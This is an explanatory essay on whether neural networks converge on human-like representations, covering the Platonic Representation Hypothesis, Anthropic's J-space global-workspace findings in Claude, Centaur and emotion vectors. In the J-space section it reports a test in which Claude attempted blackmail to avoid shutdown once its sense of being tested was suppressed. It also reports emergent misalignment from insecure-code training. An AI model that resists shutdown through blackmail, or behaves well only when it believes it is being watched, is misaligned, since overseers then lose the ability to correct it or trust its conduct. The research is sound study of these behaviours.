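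Merlin and Toneva go too far in concluding that likeness to the brain is crucial for language ability. In each test, they trained a simple classifier to read a linguistic property, such as a word's part of speech, from the model's internal activity. This measured how easily the information could be extracted, not how well the model used it. The altered model predicted text, the task it was built for, about as well as the control, because they only compared pairs that performed similarly on this task.

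There is also a simpler explanation. When someone reads the word "dog" in a sentence, their brain responds to the word's meaning and its place in the sentence. To make a model useless for predicting that response, training has to remove or hide information about meaning and grammar, so tests for this information will find less of it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that brains and language models carry much of the same information about sentences, but it does not establish that a model has to arrange this information as a brain does.

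### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues make the bolder claim that as networks improve, they converge on the same representation, whatever their design and whatever kind of data they learn from. They call this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of real objects on a wall. On this view, pictures and sentences are different shadows of one world, and networks trained on either will come to represent the world itself.

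Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision networks and found that those that did well on more tasks were more similar to each other, whereas weak networks varied widely. They then used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia to compare each picture's neighbours in vision models with its caption's neighbours in language models. Better language models shared more neighbours with the vision models, even though they had learned only from text. The highest overlap was about 0.16, which is 16 times the chance level but still means that most of the neighbours differed. They leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

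Their main explanation is that every task rules out some representations. If each task ruled out nine-tenths of those that remained, 1 in 100 would be left after two tasks and 1 in 10 billion after ten. Few representations would therefore work for a system that can do very many tasks. They add that larger networks are more likely to be able to reach the best representation, and that training tends to favour simple solutions. If this is right, it should also apply to brains, which face the same world and many of the same tasks.

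But some differences between representations don't affect performance on any task. Suppose a network doubles one of its internal numbers and halves the weight that the next step gives it. The distances between items change but the output doesn't, so both versions fit any amount of data equally well. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a very simple network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Under plain training, none of the 48 pairs of separately trained networks matched closely on distances or neighbours, however much data they had. When training also penalised large weights, pairs matched reliably with 4,096 or more examples. The problem was less severe in larger image networks, where all 96 pairs matched on neighbours after training on 250,000 images, even without the penalty. As with grid cells, whether networks converge can depend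 on a technical choice in training as well as on the task.

Philosophers and computer scientists have also asked what the networks are supposed to converge on. Huh and colleagues propose a representation in which the similarity of two events reflects how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. For example, if a dog appears in 5% of scenes, a leash in 1%, and both in 0.8%, they occur together 16 times as often as they would by chance, so the representation should place them close together. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different models share a structure of meanings but objects that representations could not converge on the underlying reality in this account, because it is a set of probabilities and not a representation.

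*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that correlations cannot settle what a representation is about, which philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a pattern of activity appears in response to horses, and also to cows on a dark night, it might mean "horse" and sometimes be wrong, or "horse or cow in the dark" and always be right. Even if two networks shared this pattern perfectly, we would not know which meaning is correct. This is a fair objection to the claim that networks discover reality, but it matters less to whether they resemble each other or us.

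### Plato, Aristotle and the replies

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, February 2026) made the first major correction, showing that larger networks can look more similar merely because they are larger. One reason is their width, the number of values they produce for each item. If two networks produced d purely random values for each of n items, their expected CKA would be about d/(d + n). With 1,024 items and 1,024 values per item, two networks with nothing in common would score 0.5, and with 8,192 values per item they would score 0.89. The effect is smaller in real networks because their activity is less random, but width still raises the score.

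The other reason is that deeper networks allow more comparisons. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers each give 2,304. The more comparisons there are, the higher the best score will be by chance.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and repeating the whole analysis many times. This gives a threshold, t, that unrelated data would rarely exceed. They then rescaled each score, s:

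corrected score = (s − t) / (1 − t)

With a threshold of 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2, and any score below the threshold becomes 0. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise describes the link between performance and similarity as limited to neighbour overlap.

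Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker hypothesis, named after Plato's student Aristotle, that networks converge on which items are close to each other but not on the overall arrangement or the exact distances. The Platonic hypothesis implies this weaker one, so their results narrow the original hypothesis without refuting it.

Even the claim about neighbours looks weaker with more data. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, increased the number of items from 1,024 to 15 million while still counting the ten nearest neighbours. The overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With few items, both models may have the same nearest neighbour because no better match is available. With millions, their nearest neighbours can be different but equally reasonable, such as a car in the same pose for the vision model and a caption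 about the same make of car in any pose for the language model.

An overlap of 0.008 is still far above chance, which is less than one in a million with that many items. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, the overlap barely changed as the set grew. They conclude that vision and language models agree on broad categories but arrange the details within them differently. Longer captions increased the overlap only up to a point, so missing detail in the text doesn't fully explain the gap. They also found that among newer language models, higher scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge no longer came with greater similarity to the vision model.

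In September, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputed the conclusion that networks agree only locally. Gröger and colleagues had compared a local measure that ignores distances with global measures that depend on them, so it was unclear whether locality or the use of distances explained their result. You, Jang and colleagues added a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, they connected all the items using links with the shortest possible total length, then counted how many links two models shared. After correction, this overlap also rose with the models' ability.

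Next, they required shared links to have similar lengths. At a moderately strict setting, a link whose length differed by 10% between the models counted as about 0.39 of a full match, and the average score fell to between 35 and 39% of its original value. At a setting ten times stricter, the score fell below 6% and also rose less strongly with ability. In their view, models increasingly agree on which things are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how closely.

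Shi and colleagues replied to all of these papers in October. They found that about 88% of the links shared by two models in this kind of cable network joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the supposedly global measure was mostly local.

Their criticism of the February correction matters more. The correction can penalise larger models too heavily, because its threshold tends to follow whichever pair of layers has the highest chance level, even if the best match came from a different pair. Suppose a small model has a raw score of 0.4 and a threshold of 0.1, while a large one has a raw score of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.3. Their corrected scores are 0.33 and 0.29, so the small model now looks better. Shi and colleagues found such a reversal in one real family of models, where a correlation of 0.68 between size and CKA became −0.85 after correction. When they chose the middle or last layer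 in advance, the direction of the trend stayed the same after correction in all four families they tested. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

That conclusion is reasonable, but it does not restore the original claim. Two of the four families had only three model sizes, and three models will fall in perfect order by chance one time in six. Preparing the data in a different standard way also reversed the trend in one family, for both neighbour overlap and CKA, so the trend is not yet firmly established.

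Shi and colleagues also argue that the collapse Koepke and colleagues reported came at least partly from comparing models in finer detail, which any larger set of items requires. But their own experiments suggest that the collapse also reflects a real difference between vision and language models. When they enlarged a set of pictures from 256 to 16,384, the overlap between the two kinds of model fell roughly tenfold, from 0.091 to 0.0085. The overlap between language models that differed only in their random starting weights hardly changed. So models can agree closely on fine detail, but those trained on pictures do not agree this closely with those trained on text.

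Nearly all of this evidence compares networks with each other. It bears on brains only if brains are converging on the same representation, and networks could well resemble each other while differing from brains. The training data is also less independent of people than the story about Plato's cave suggests. People choose what to photograph and write captions about what they notice, and language models learn from text that people wrote. Some of the likeness between language models and brains may therefore come from human choices and writing rather than from the structure of the world. The edge detectors of 1996 are better evidence in this respect, because they were learned from unlabelled pictures of nature.

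### Shared maps and different motives

An AGI trained on pictures and text would probably divide the world into many of the same broad categories as people. Quite different networks already share these categories, and a system that could not tell dogs from cars could not do much human work. The evidence gives much less reason to expect the same fine detail, and none of it shows that a general intelligence must have either the categories or the detail.

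Systems with similar representations may also think differently, just as two drivers with the same map can take different routes. The measures described here compare responses to a picture or a sentence, so they reveal little about the steps by which a system reasons from one thought to the next. Nor do they show whether a network has anything like a global workspace, a small shared store that many specialised processes can use.

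Similar representations would imply even less about motives. Bostrom's point that intelligence can serve almost any goal applies to representations too. In principle, engineers could take a network that has learned to judge chess positions and train it to lose by reversing its reward function, the rule that scores its actions. The network could keep most of what it had learned about chess.

Shen and colleagues found that language models showed some of their strongest similarity to the brain's limbic regions, which people often associate with emotion. In the brain map they used, the limbic network includes the tips of the temporal lobes, which also help store the meanings of words. A language model could therefore resemble these regions because it represents meanings, without having any emotions. To find out whether a model has something like fear, researchers would have to study what it tries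 to avoid and why, as well as where it places the word "fear" among other words.

Shared representations could still affect motives indirectly. People can more easily train a machine to avoid harming anyone if it already has a concept of harm close to theirs. A machine with completely alien concepts might have no category that matched the instruction. But a machine needs much the same concept to cause harm deliberately, so having it makes humanlike values easier to teach without making them more likely to arise on their own.

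## Has a humanlike organisation of thought appeared inside language models?

To find out how a system gets from one thought to the next, researchers have to change its internal states while it works and see how its answers change. They can do this with language models, but rarely with people. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) did it with Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They concluded that the models had developed something like a global workspace, the shared store at the centre of one prominent theory of human thought.

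### Global workspace theory

The psychologist Bernard Baars set out the theory in 1988. It describes the brain as a collection of specialised processes that work side by side, mostly without access to each other's results. One process recognises faces, while another keeps the body upright. When a piece of information enters the workspace, it becomes available to all the processes. A driver on a familiar road steers without thinking. If a child steps off the kerb, the sight enters the driver's workspace, and the driver can brake, shout a warning and describe the incident afterwards.

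Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed this into a theory about nerve cells. They proposed that cells with long fibres, which connect distant parts of the cortex, amplify one piece of information and share it widely. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe the main evidence, an effect they call ignition. About a quarter of a second after a person sees something strong enough to notice, brain activity suddenly amplifies itself and spreads. A fainter stimulus causes only a local response that soon dies away. A stimulus at the threshold sometimes produces the full response and sometimes the local one, with little in between.

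Gurnee and colleagues looked for five properties that the theory associates with the contents of the workspace:

- Report: a person can put the thought into words.
- Deliberate control: a person can call the thought to mind and hold it there.
- Use in reasoning: the thought can serve as a step towards a conclusion.
- Flexible reuse: the same thought can serve many different tasks.
- Selectivity: most of the brain's activity lacks these properties and runs automatically.

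### The Jacobian lens

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them through many layers. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers. Each layer reads this list and adds to its numbers. After the last layer, a fixed table converts the list into a score for each token in the model's vocabulary, and these scores determine what the model writes next. The lists in earlier layers are harder to interpret because they may encode the same information in a different format.

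Gurnee and colleagues translated them with a tool they call the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which works in three steps:

1. Take the list at one layer and one place in a text, change it very slightly, and measure how the lists in the final layer change, both at that place and at all later ones.
2. Average these effects over many places in 1,000 different prompts.
3. Use the average to translate any list from that layer into the final layer's format, then apply the model's own table to get a score for each word.

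The highest-scoring words are those that the internal state disposes the model to say, now or later. In practice, the researchers use calculus to work out the effects of all possible small changes. This gives a grid of numbers called a Jacobian. In symbols:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts, places t, and places t′ at or after t

word scores = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ,t is the list of numbers at layer ℓ and place t, and W_U is the model's table. "Norm" rescales the translated list, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities.

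The averaging matters because a state can lead to different words in different contexts. Suppose a small change towards the idea of France raises the score for "France" by 0.4 in each of ten prompts. It also raises the score for "Paris" by 2, but only in the one prompt that asks for a capital city. The average effect is 0.4 for "France" and 0.2 for "Paris", so the lens labels the state "France".

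The lens gives each word a direction, which is a pattern of changes to the list that makes the model more likely to output that word. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of states that can be built from a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, the J-space. They can also swap two words by measuring how strongly a state points in each word's direction and exchanging the two amounts, leaving the rest of the state unchanged.

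### Reporting and controlling a thought

In one test, the researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, the lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced the state for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", Claude said "Rugby". This is unsurprising, because the lens is used to find states that make the model say particular words.

In a harder test, the researchers checked whether the J-space matters more for reports than the rest of what the model represents about a concept. They split Claude's representation of each concept into the part inside the J-space, which accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variation, and the remainder. They then swapped concepts using one part or the other, at equal strength. Swapping the J-space part put the new word among Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

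To test deliberate control, researchers told Claude to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. As Claude wrote the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, although Claude wrote neither number. When they told Claude to ignore a concept, the concept appeared in the lens readings less often than when they told Claude to think about it, but more often than when they gave no instruction. People told not to think of a white bear have a similar problem.

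### Reasoning with it and reusing it

Other experiments changed an intermediate step in Claude's reasoning. Claude completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", Claude answered "6". Across 50 such questions, swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

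Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the numbers, which suggests that Claude used the animal to find the number. If the animal swap had changed the answer directly, because the direction for "spider" contained a little of the direction for "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth. The steps of longer calculations also appeared in order. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers of Opus 4.5.

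The evidence for flexible reuse is less consistent. When the researchers swapped "France" for "China", Claude changed its answers about the capital, language and continent accordingly. But across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, such swaps produced the right new answer only 76 times (40%), or 101 times (53%) at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may find the wrong directions for them.

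### What runs without it

The clearest evidence for selectivity comes from an experiment with eight passages. Claude read a passage in Spanish, for example, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its J-space. When they asked which language the passage was in, Claude said French. When they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, and it still noticed when someone had inserted a French sentence.

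The word "Spanish" appeared in the J-space about equally often in all of these tasks, so its presence alone did not determine whether Claude used it. Claude continued in Spanish after the swap, so it must also have represented the language outside the J-space.

A second experiment used Claude's ability to track the length of a line, which it relies on to place line breaks. While Claude was continuing a text, no character counts appeared in the J-space, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not change where it ended the line. When the researchers asked how long the line was, the count did appear, and the same swap changed Claude's answer from 46 to 65.

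Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the J-space as a whole. Across a band of layers, they removed the ten strongest word directions at every position in the text, except those for words that Claude was about to write. Claude could still write fluently, judge whether a review was positive, and find answers in a passage. But its accuracy on questions requiring two steps of reasoning fell almost to zero when the suppression was strongest. It also became worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at summarising, translating and writing sonnets.

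This resembles the human division between automatic and deliberate thinking, but not exactly. Claude kept its ability to answer multiple-choice exam questions, which most people would have to think about, and lost much of its ability to answer trivia questions. Gurnee and colleagues suggest defining a model's automatic tasks as those that do not need the J-space, but that would make it true by definition that automatic tasks run without it. The finding is informative only if people can say beforehand which tasks should be automatic, as they plausibly could for continuing a Spanish text.

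Removing the J-space did much less harm to Claude's performance on school mathematics problems when Claude wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. So writing can take over some of the work that Claude would otherwise do internally, as it does for a person using pencil and paper.

### The assistant's point of view

The J-space already exists in a model that has only learned to predict text, and post-training changes what it contains, according to Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026). In one example, a user mentions taking a dangerous dose of medication without seeming to realise the danger. "WARNING" and "dangerous" appear in the post-trained model's J-space while it is still reading the message, whereas in the earlier model they appear only once it begins to reply. What appears in the earlier model before then seems to be about the user.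 When the post-trained model plays a fictional character, "fictional" and "disclaimer" appear at the start of its turns.

Anthropic describes this as the J-space acquiring Claude's point of view. At least part of it has a simpler explanation. The lens detects words that a state makes more likely later, and post-training trains the model to reply as a helpful assistant, so "dangerous" may appear early because the model is preparing a warning. That would still be a change in how the model reads, but it need not involve anything like a self.

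The J-space can also contain assessments that Claude does not express. In a test scenario where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space before it had written anything. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. After the researchers removed the directions for such words, it attempted blackmail in 13 runs (7%). This suggests that Claude had behaved well partly because it suspected a test. But after the removal, Claude also wrote that the scenario was a test in only 3% of runs, down from 71%, so part of the effect may have come from this change in its written reasoning.

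### How close is it to a brain's workspace?

Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery "a landmark in consciousness research". They accept that the J-space makes information available for report and flexible reasoning, the first of two abilities they require of a conscious machine. The second is self-monitoring, and they see preliminary signs of it, such as the word "damn" appearing after Claude fails to suppress a thought. They also see a human parallel in Claude's false account of how it adds.

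Dehaene and Naccache's commentary is well informed but not fully independent. They helped to create the theory, Anthropic invited them to comment, and some of the experiments followed their suggestions. In one of these, the researchers gave Claude a passage about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and asked it to name either the country the passage implied or a different one. Removing "France" from the early part of the J-space barely affected Claude's ability to name France, but when asked for a different country, Claude wrongly answered "France" about five times as often. Dehaene and Naccache compare this with the prefrontal cortex's role in holding back an obvious response.

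Gurnee and colleagues are less sure that information enters the J-space in an all-or-none way. To test this, they blended the input for two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, Claude's internal state shifted gradually with the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, it switched sharply from one country to the other. This resembles ignition, but Claude's state as a whole made much the same switch, not only the part in the J-space. The switch may therefore show only that the network settles on one reading of an ambiguous word, not that thoughts compete to enter a workspace.

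The capacity of the J-space also appears closer to that of human working memory than it did at first. People can keep about three or four things in working memory. The J-space typically contains about 25 active word directions, but many of them are related. After reading only "shark", Claude also had "whale", "fish" and "ocean" in its J-space. When it read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present at a time across all the relevant layers, and only one or two in any single layer. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that the contents may be best understood as one overall state of mind.

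A bigger difference is that the brain's workspace depends on loops, in which signals return to the areas they came from and keep a thought active. A language model processes each token in a single pass from the first layer to the last. Dehaene and Naccache accept that later layers can build on earlier ones, and that each word the model writes becomes part of its next input. Feeding words back in this way gives the model a kind of loop, but only while it is producing text.

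They expect Claude's sense of self, if it has one, to be very unlike a person's, because it has no body that produces pleasure and pain, and no lasting memories of its own past. These differences matter for humanlikeness even if the J-space is a genuine workspace.

None of these results settles whether Claude has experiences. Gurnee and colleagues take no position. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) answers no to the question in his title, *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?* Dehaene and Naccache think the supposed further mystery of experience will disappear once scientists understand how conscious information is processed, but many philosophers disagree. *J-Space*, an explainer on the AI site Hugging Face, concludes that the work does not show whether Claude has experiences. Suppressing the J-space made Claude describe its own experience in flatter,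 more mechanical language, but it had the same effect on Claude's descriptions of imaginary people.

### Does the lens find what it was built to find?

In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel (2026) objects that the analysis starts from what a model is disposed to say. He thinks reportable information would naturally be useful in reasoning too, so most of the five properties follow without any special workspace. For example, what Gurnee and colleagues call broadcasting might only mean that later layers tend to use information that is likely to affect the output.

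This is a strong objection to treating the J-space as a test for consciousness. It is weaker against the claim that Claude organises its processing in this way. A model could reach its answers through one process and explain them through another, as Claude seems to do when asked how it added two numbers. So experiments were needed to show that changing the "spider" Claude can report also changes the number of legs it gives.

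Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out which directions the lens favours. They showed that its response to a direction is the product of three quantities:

strength of response = a × ρ_τ × ρ_c

The first, a, is the average size of the effect that a small change in that direction has on the final layer. The other two run from 0 to 1 and measure how consistent the effect is across later places in the text (ρ_τ) and across different contexts (ρ_c). If one direction has an effect of 10, with ρ_τ = 0.9 and ρ_c = 0.1, its score is 10 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.9. Another direction with an effect of only 2, but with ρ_τ = 0.9 and ρ_c = 0.8, scores 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.44, so the lens favours it. In tests on four models whose weights anyone can download, J-lens directions scored higher than random ones on all three quantities.

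Ostrow and colleagues take no position on whether these directions form a global workspace, but their result affects how strong each piece of evidence for one is. Gurnee and colleagues count two properties of the J-space's contents as signs of a workspace. The contents persist from word to word, and later parts of the network strongly amplify them. We would expect a method that selects steady directions with large effects to find both. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changes the author Claude names but not the language it writes in, which is better evidence because the method does not guarantee it.

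The structure may also vary between models. In Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens directions fall into three blocks of layers. The early block has little readable content, Gurnee and colleagues identify the long middle block as the workspace, and the short final block prepares the next word. They call their boundary between the last two "somewhat post-hoc" and acknowledge that the blocks are less distinct in some models. Hoel cites an early analysis of open models that found no such sharp division, but he warns that it was not an exact replication.

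Outside researchers repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, with mixed results. They reproduced some of the effects on reports, deliberate control and translation between languages, but not the results on planning rhymes or multi-step arithmetic. On two-step factual questions, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step, so they could not confirm that the model used that step. The failures could be due to Qwen being a weaker model than Sonnet 4.5, or to errors in the replication. *JLence* makes further checks easier by rebuilding the lens for small Qwen and Gemma models that run on a single Mac.

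*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, lists whether a language model alone has a global workspace as "Debated". It describes agents as closer to global workspace theory when engineers give them a shared memory that feeds separate modules for perception, planning and action. But such a memory would be weak evidence of convergence, because engineers put it there on purpose.

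### Why would a network develop a workspace?

Nobody programmed the J-space or rewarded Claude for having one, but the network's design made it easier for one to develop. Every layer reads from and adds to the same list of numbers, so the layers had a shared channel from the start. Training only had to set aside part of that channel for information with many uses.

A language model might develop a humanlike organisation of thought because a common format for information reduces the number of connections it needs. Suppose ten processes produce information about countries and ten others use it. If each pair had its own format, the network would need 100 connections. With a common format, each process needs only one connection, to write or read that format, for a total of 20. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that a global workspace may be a universal solution for flexible thinking, which brains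 and machines both arrive at because it works. If so, an AGI with a quite different design might develop one too.

But Claude learned from human writing, which offers another explanation. If global workspace theory is right, people can put into words only what has entered their own workspace. Books and websites are then largely a record of what human workspaces contained, in roughly the order that one thought led to another. A network that learns to predict this record might learn to imitate the process that produced it. If so, an AGI that learned mainly from something other than human writing might have no such workspace.

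The comparison also depends on a disputed theory of how the brain works, because Gurnee and colleagues compared Claude with that theory rather than with brain recordings. If the theory is wrong, Claude may be more like the theory than like people. Even if it is right, the resemblance is not specifically to humans, since Dehaene and Naccache think other animals also have a workspace. A chimpanzee could share this organisation and still be unable to do most human intellectual work.

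Researchers could try to separate the two explanations by studying a capable network that has never learned from people, such as the Go program AlphaGo Zero. They could adapt the lens to look for states that make particular later moves more likely, then test whether the program uses those states for several kinds of calculation. If they found a small shared store, human writing could not have caused it. Finding none would be harder to interpret, because playing a single game may not require enough flexibility for a workspace to be useful.

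## How humanlike does training on human writing make a model?

Human writing may explain why Claude developed something like a global workspace, and it could make language models humanlike in other ways too. People write about what they believe, want and feel. An angry customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so a network that can distinguish the two will predict the next words better. Training for good predictions therefore favours a model of human feelings, even if developers do not ask for one. This does not require brainlike hardware. Researchers disagree about how deep the resulting likeness is.

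### From predicting text to playing an assistant

A base model is a language model that has learned to predict text but has had no post-training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a story about Linda, who asks an ex-colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. In the model's completion, David gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model had to keep track of what each character knew and work out what David's ambition would lead him to do.

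A base model can already serve as a crude assistant. A developer writes the opening of a dialogue between a user and a helpful AI, inserts the user's question, and lets the model predict the AI's reply. Post-training then adjusts the weights to make good replies more probable.

On one view, which Marks and colleagues discuss, each training example works like evidence about what sort of character the assistant is. Suppose a model starts out 99% confident that the assistant is honest and 1% that it is malicious. Suppose also that an honest assistant would put a security hole in a program 1% of the time, and a malicious one 50% of the time. After one training example with such a hole, Bayes' rule gives

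P(malicious) = (0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.34

A second example raises this to 0.96. These numbers are invented, but Jan Betley and colleagues observed the effect in 2025, when models they had trained to write insecure code also expressed a desire to harm people in conversations unrelated to programming. This did not happen when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code. An honest assistant might well comply with such a request, so complying is little evidence of malice. Marks and colleagues think the view is somewhat too strong as a full account of post-training, but it explains why a model can generalise from a narrow lesson much as a reader would judge a character.

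### Centaur and its critics

If human writing teaches a model how people think, a little extra training should make it good at predicting what they do. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) tested this with Psych-101, a collection of records from 160 psychology experiments, with each session written out as text. In these experiments, about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices, such as which of two slot machines to play.

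They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, to predict the choices. They left its original weights alone and added a small set of new ones, equal to 0.15% of the total. The result was Centaur. They compared it with the unmodified Llama and with models that psychologists had designed for particular kinds of experiment. The score is the average of −log p, where p is the probability a model gave to the choice a person actually made, so lower is better:

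| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a new subject | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

On the first test, Centaur's score is equivalent to giving every choice people actually made a probability of 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the psychologists' models. Llama nearly matched the psychologists' models, which were built for the purpose, even though it had no special training on these choices. Centaur's internal activity also predicted brain scans better than Llama's did, although Binz and colleagues had not trained Centaur on any brain data.

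Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that the comparison put the psychologists' models at somewhat of a disadvantage, because researchers usually fit such models to each individual. Their main objection is that predicting someone's next choice is much easier than behaving like them. Suppose a person picks the left machine 53 times, notices that the right one now pays better, and picks that one 47 times. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the last 99 choices, but a player who followed it would never switch machines.

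Namazova and colleagues had Centaur play such a game by itself, with the better machine changing after 50 rounds. It adapted only weakly, and in some runs it never switched. Plain Llama, which was worse at prediction, adapted more convincingly. They compared Centaur with a simulated learner in this game, but it also behaved differently from real people in two other tasks. One was a card-sorting test that was not in its training data, and Centaur made far more errors on it than people do. Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play by itself and reported humanlike exploration, including in a task where Namazova and colleagues found that it missed the main human pattern. Whether Centaur appears humanlike therefore depends on which features of its behaviour researchers measure.

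Centaur may also be taking shortcuts. Liu and Ding replaced the instructions for four experiments with an instruction always to answer "J" (*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, 2025). Centaur didn't follow it, and still predicted people's choices better than the psychologists' models did. On two of the four tasks, it beat them even when given only the sequence of earlier choices. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on statistical cues instead of understanding the task. However, it did significantly worse without the original instructions, so it was using them to some extent. A person's earlier choices are also real evidence of that person's habits. The experiment mainly shows that beating the psychologists' models is a weaker test of understanding than it seemed.

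The cognitive scientist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues looked for human limits in Centaur and did not find them. People can usually remember about seven digits, but Centaur recalled up to 256, according to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*. When prompted, it also gave a reaction time of one millisecond. *Centaur: A model without a theory* objects that nothing in the model's design imposes even the most basic constraints of human thought, and that predicting behaviour well is not the same as explaining it. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) adds that the same method could model any behaviour, including nonhuman behaviour. In Marr's terms, Centaur matches some of what people do, but it may not use the same steps.

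Centaur can still help researchers find those steps. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) describes how they can refine a simple, readable model of one task until it predicts people's choices nearly as well as Centaur does. The readable model then serves as the explanation, and Centaur's accuracy gives an estimate of how much there is to explain.

### Human biases and the human spread of answers

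A humanlike model should make human mistakes. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5. Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues found in 2023 that language models made this kind of mistake more often as they grew larger, until the ChatGPT models, which mostly avoided it. Other biases have lasted longer. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues note in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) that both people and language models judge the logic of an argument partly by how believable its conclusion is.

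Models can also exaggerate a human bias or have one that people lack. In 2025 Vanessa Cheung and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to people and to several language models. People tend to prefer harm from inaction over harm from action, and the models showed this preference more strongly. Unlike people, most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse when the researchers reworded the question. Cheung and colleagues traced these biases to post-training.

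Even a model that gives typical human answers may not reproduce how much people differ. Suppose 60% of people answer yes to a question and 40% answer no. A model that always answers yes will match a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. A model that answers yes 60% of the time will match only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), but a thousand of its answers would show about the same split as the population. *BehaviorBench* (2026) therefore ranks models separately on predicting individuals and on matching the distribution of answers.

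Post-training seems to reduce the spread of a model's answers. In 2023, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared language models with American opinion polls and found that one post-trained model gave almost all its probability to a single answer on questions that divide the public. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), the largest test so far, reaches a similar conclusion about behaviour in experiments. It uses Psych-201, a successor to Psych-101 with about 26 million responses from 208,000 people, including children and people from several cultures.

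Developers reward an assistant for being correct and consistent, and people in experiments are often neither. Post-training can therefore give a model a more definite character while making its choices less like those of real people.

### Emotion concepts that affect behaviour

Predicting text also seems to have given models a working knowledge of emotions. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for this inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. They chose 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each about a character who felt that way, without using the word itself. They then recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories:

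emotion vector = average activity in stories about that emotion − average activity across all the emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues removed from their emotion vectors any patterns that were common in unemotional dialogues. The resulting vectors became active in situations where one would expect the emotion, even when nobody had named it. The vectors were also arranged in a humanlike way, differing mainly in how pleasant the emotion was and also in how intense it was. Psychologists most often use these two dimensions to describe human feelings. The researchers don't find this arrangement surprising, since much simpler language software might show the same pattern.

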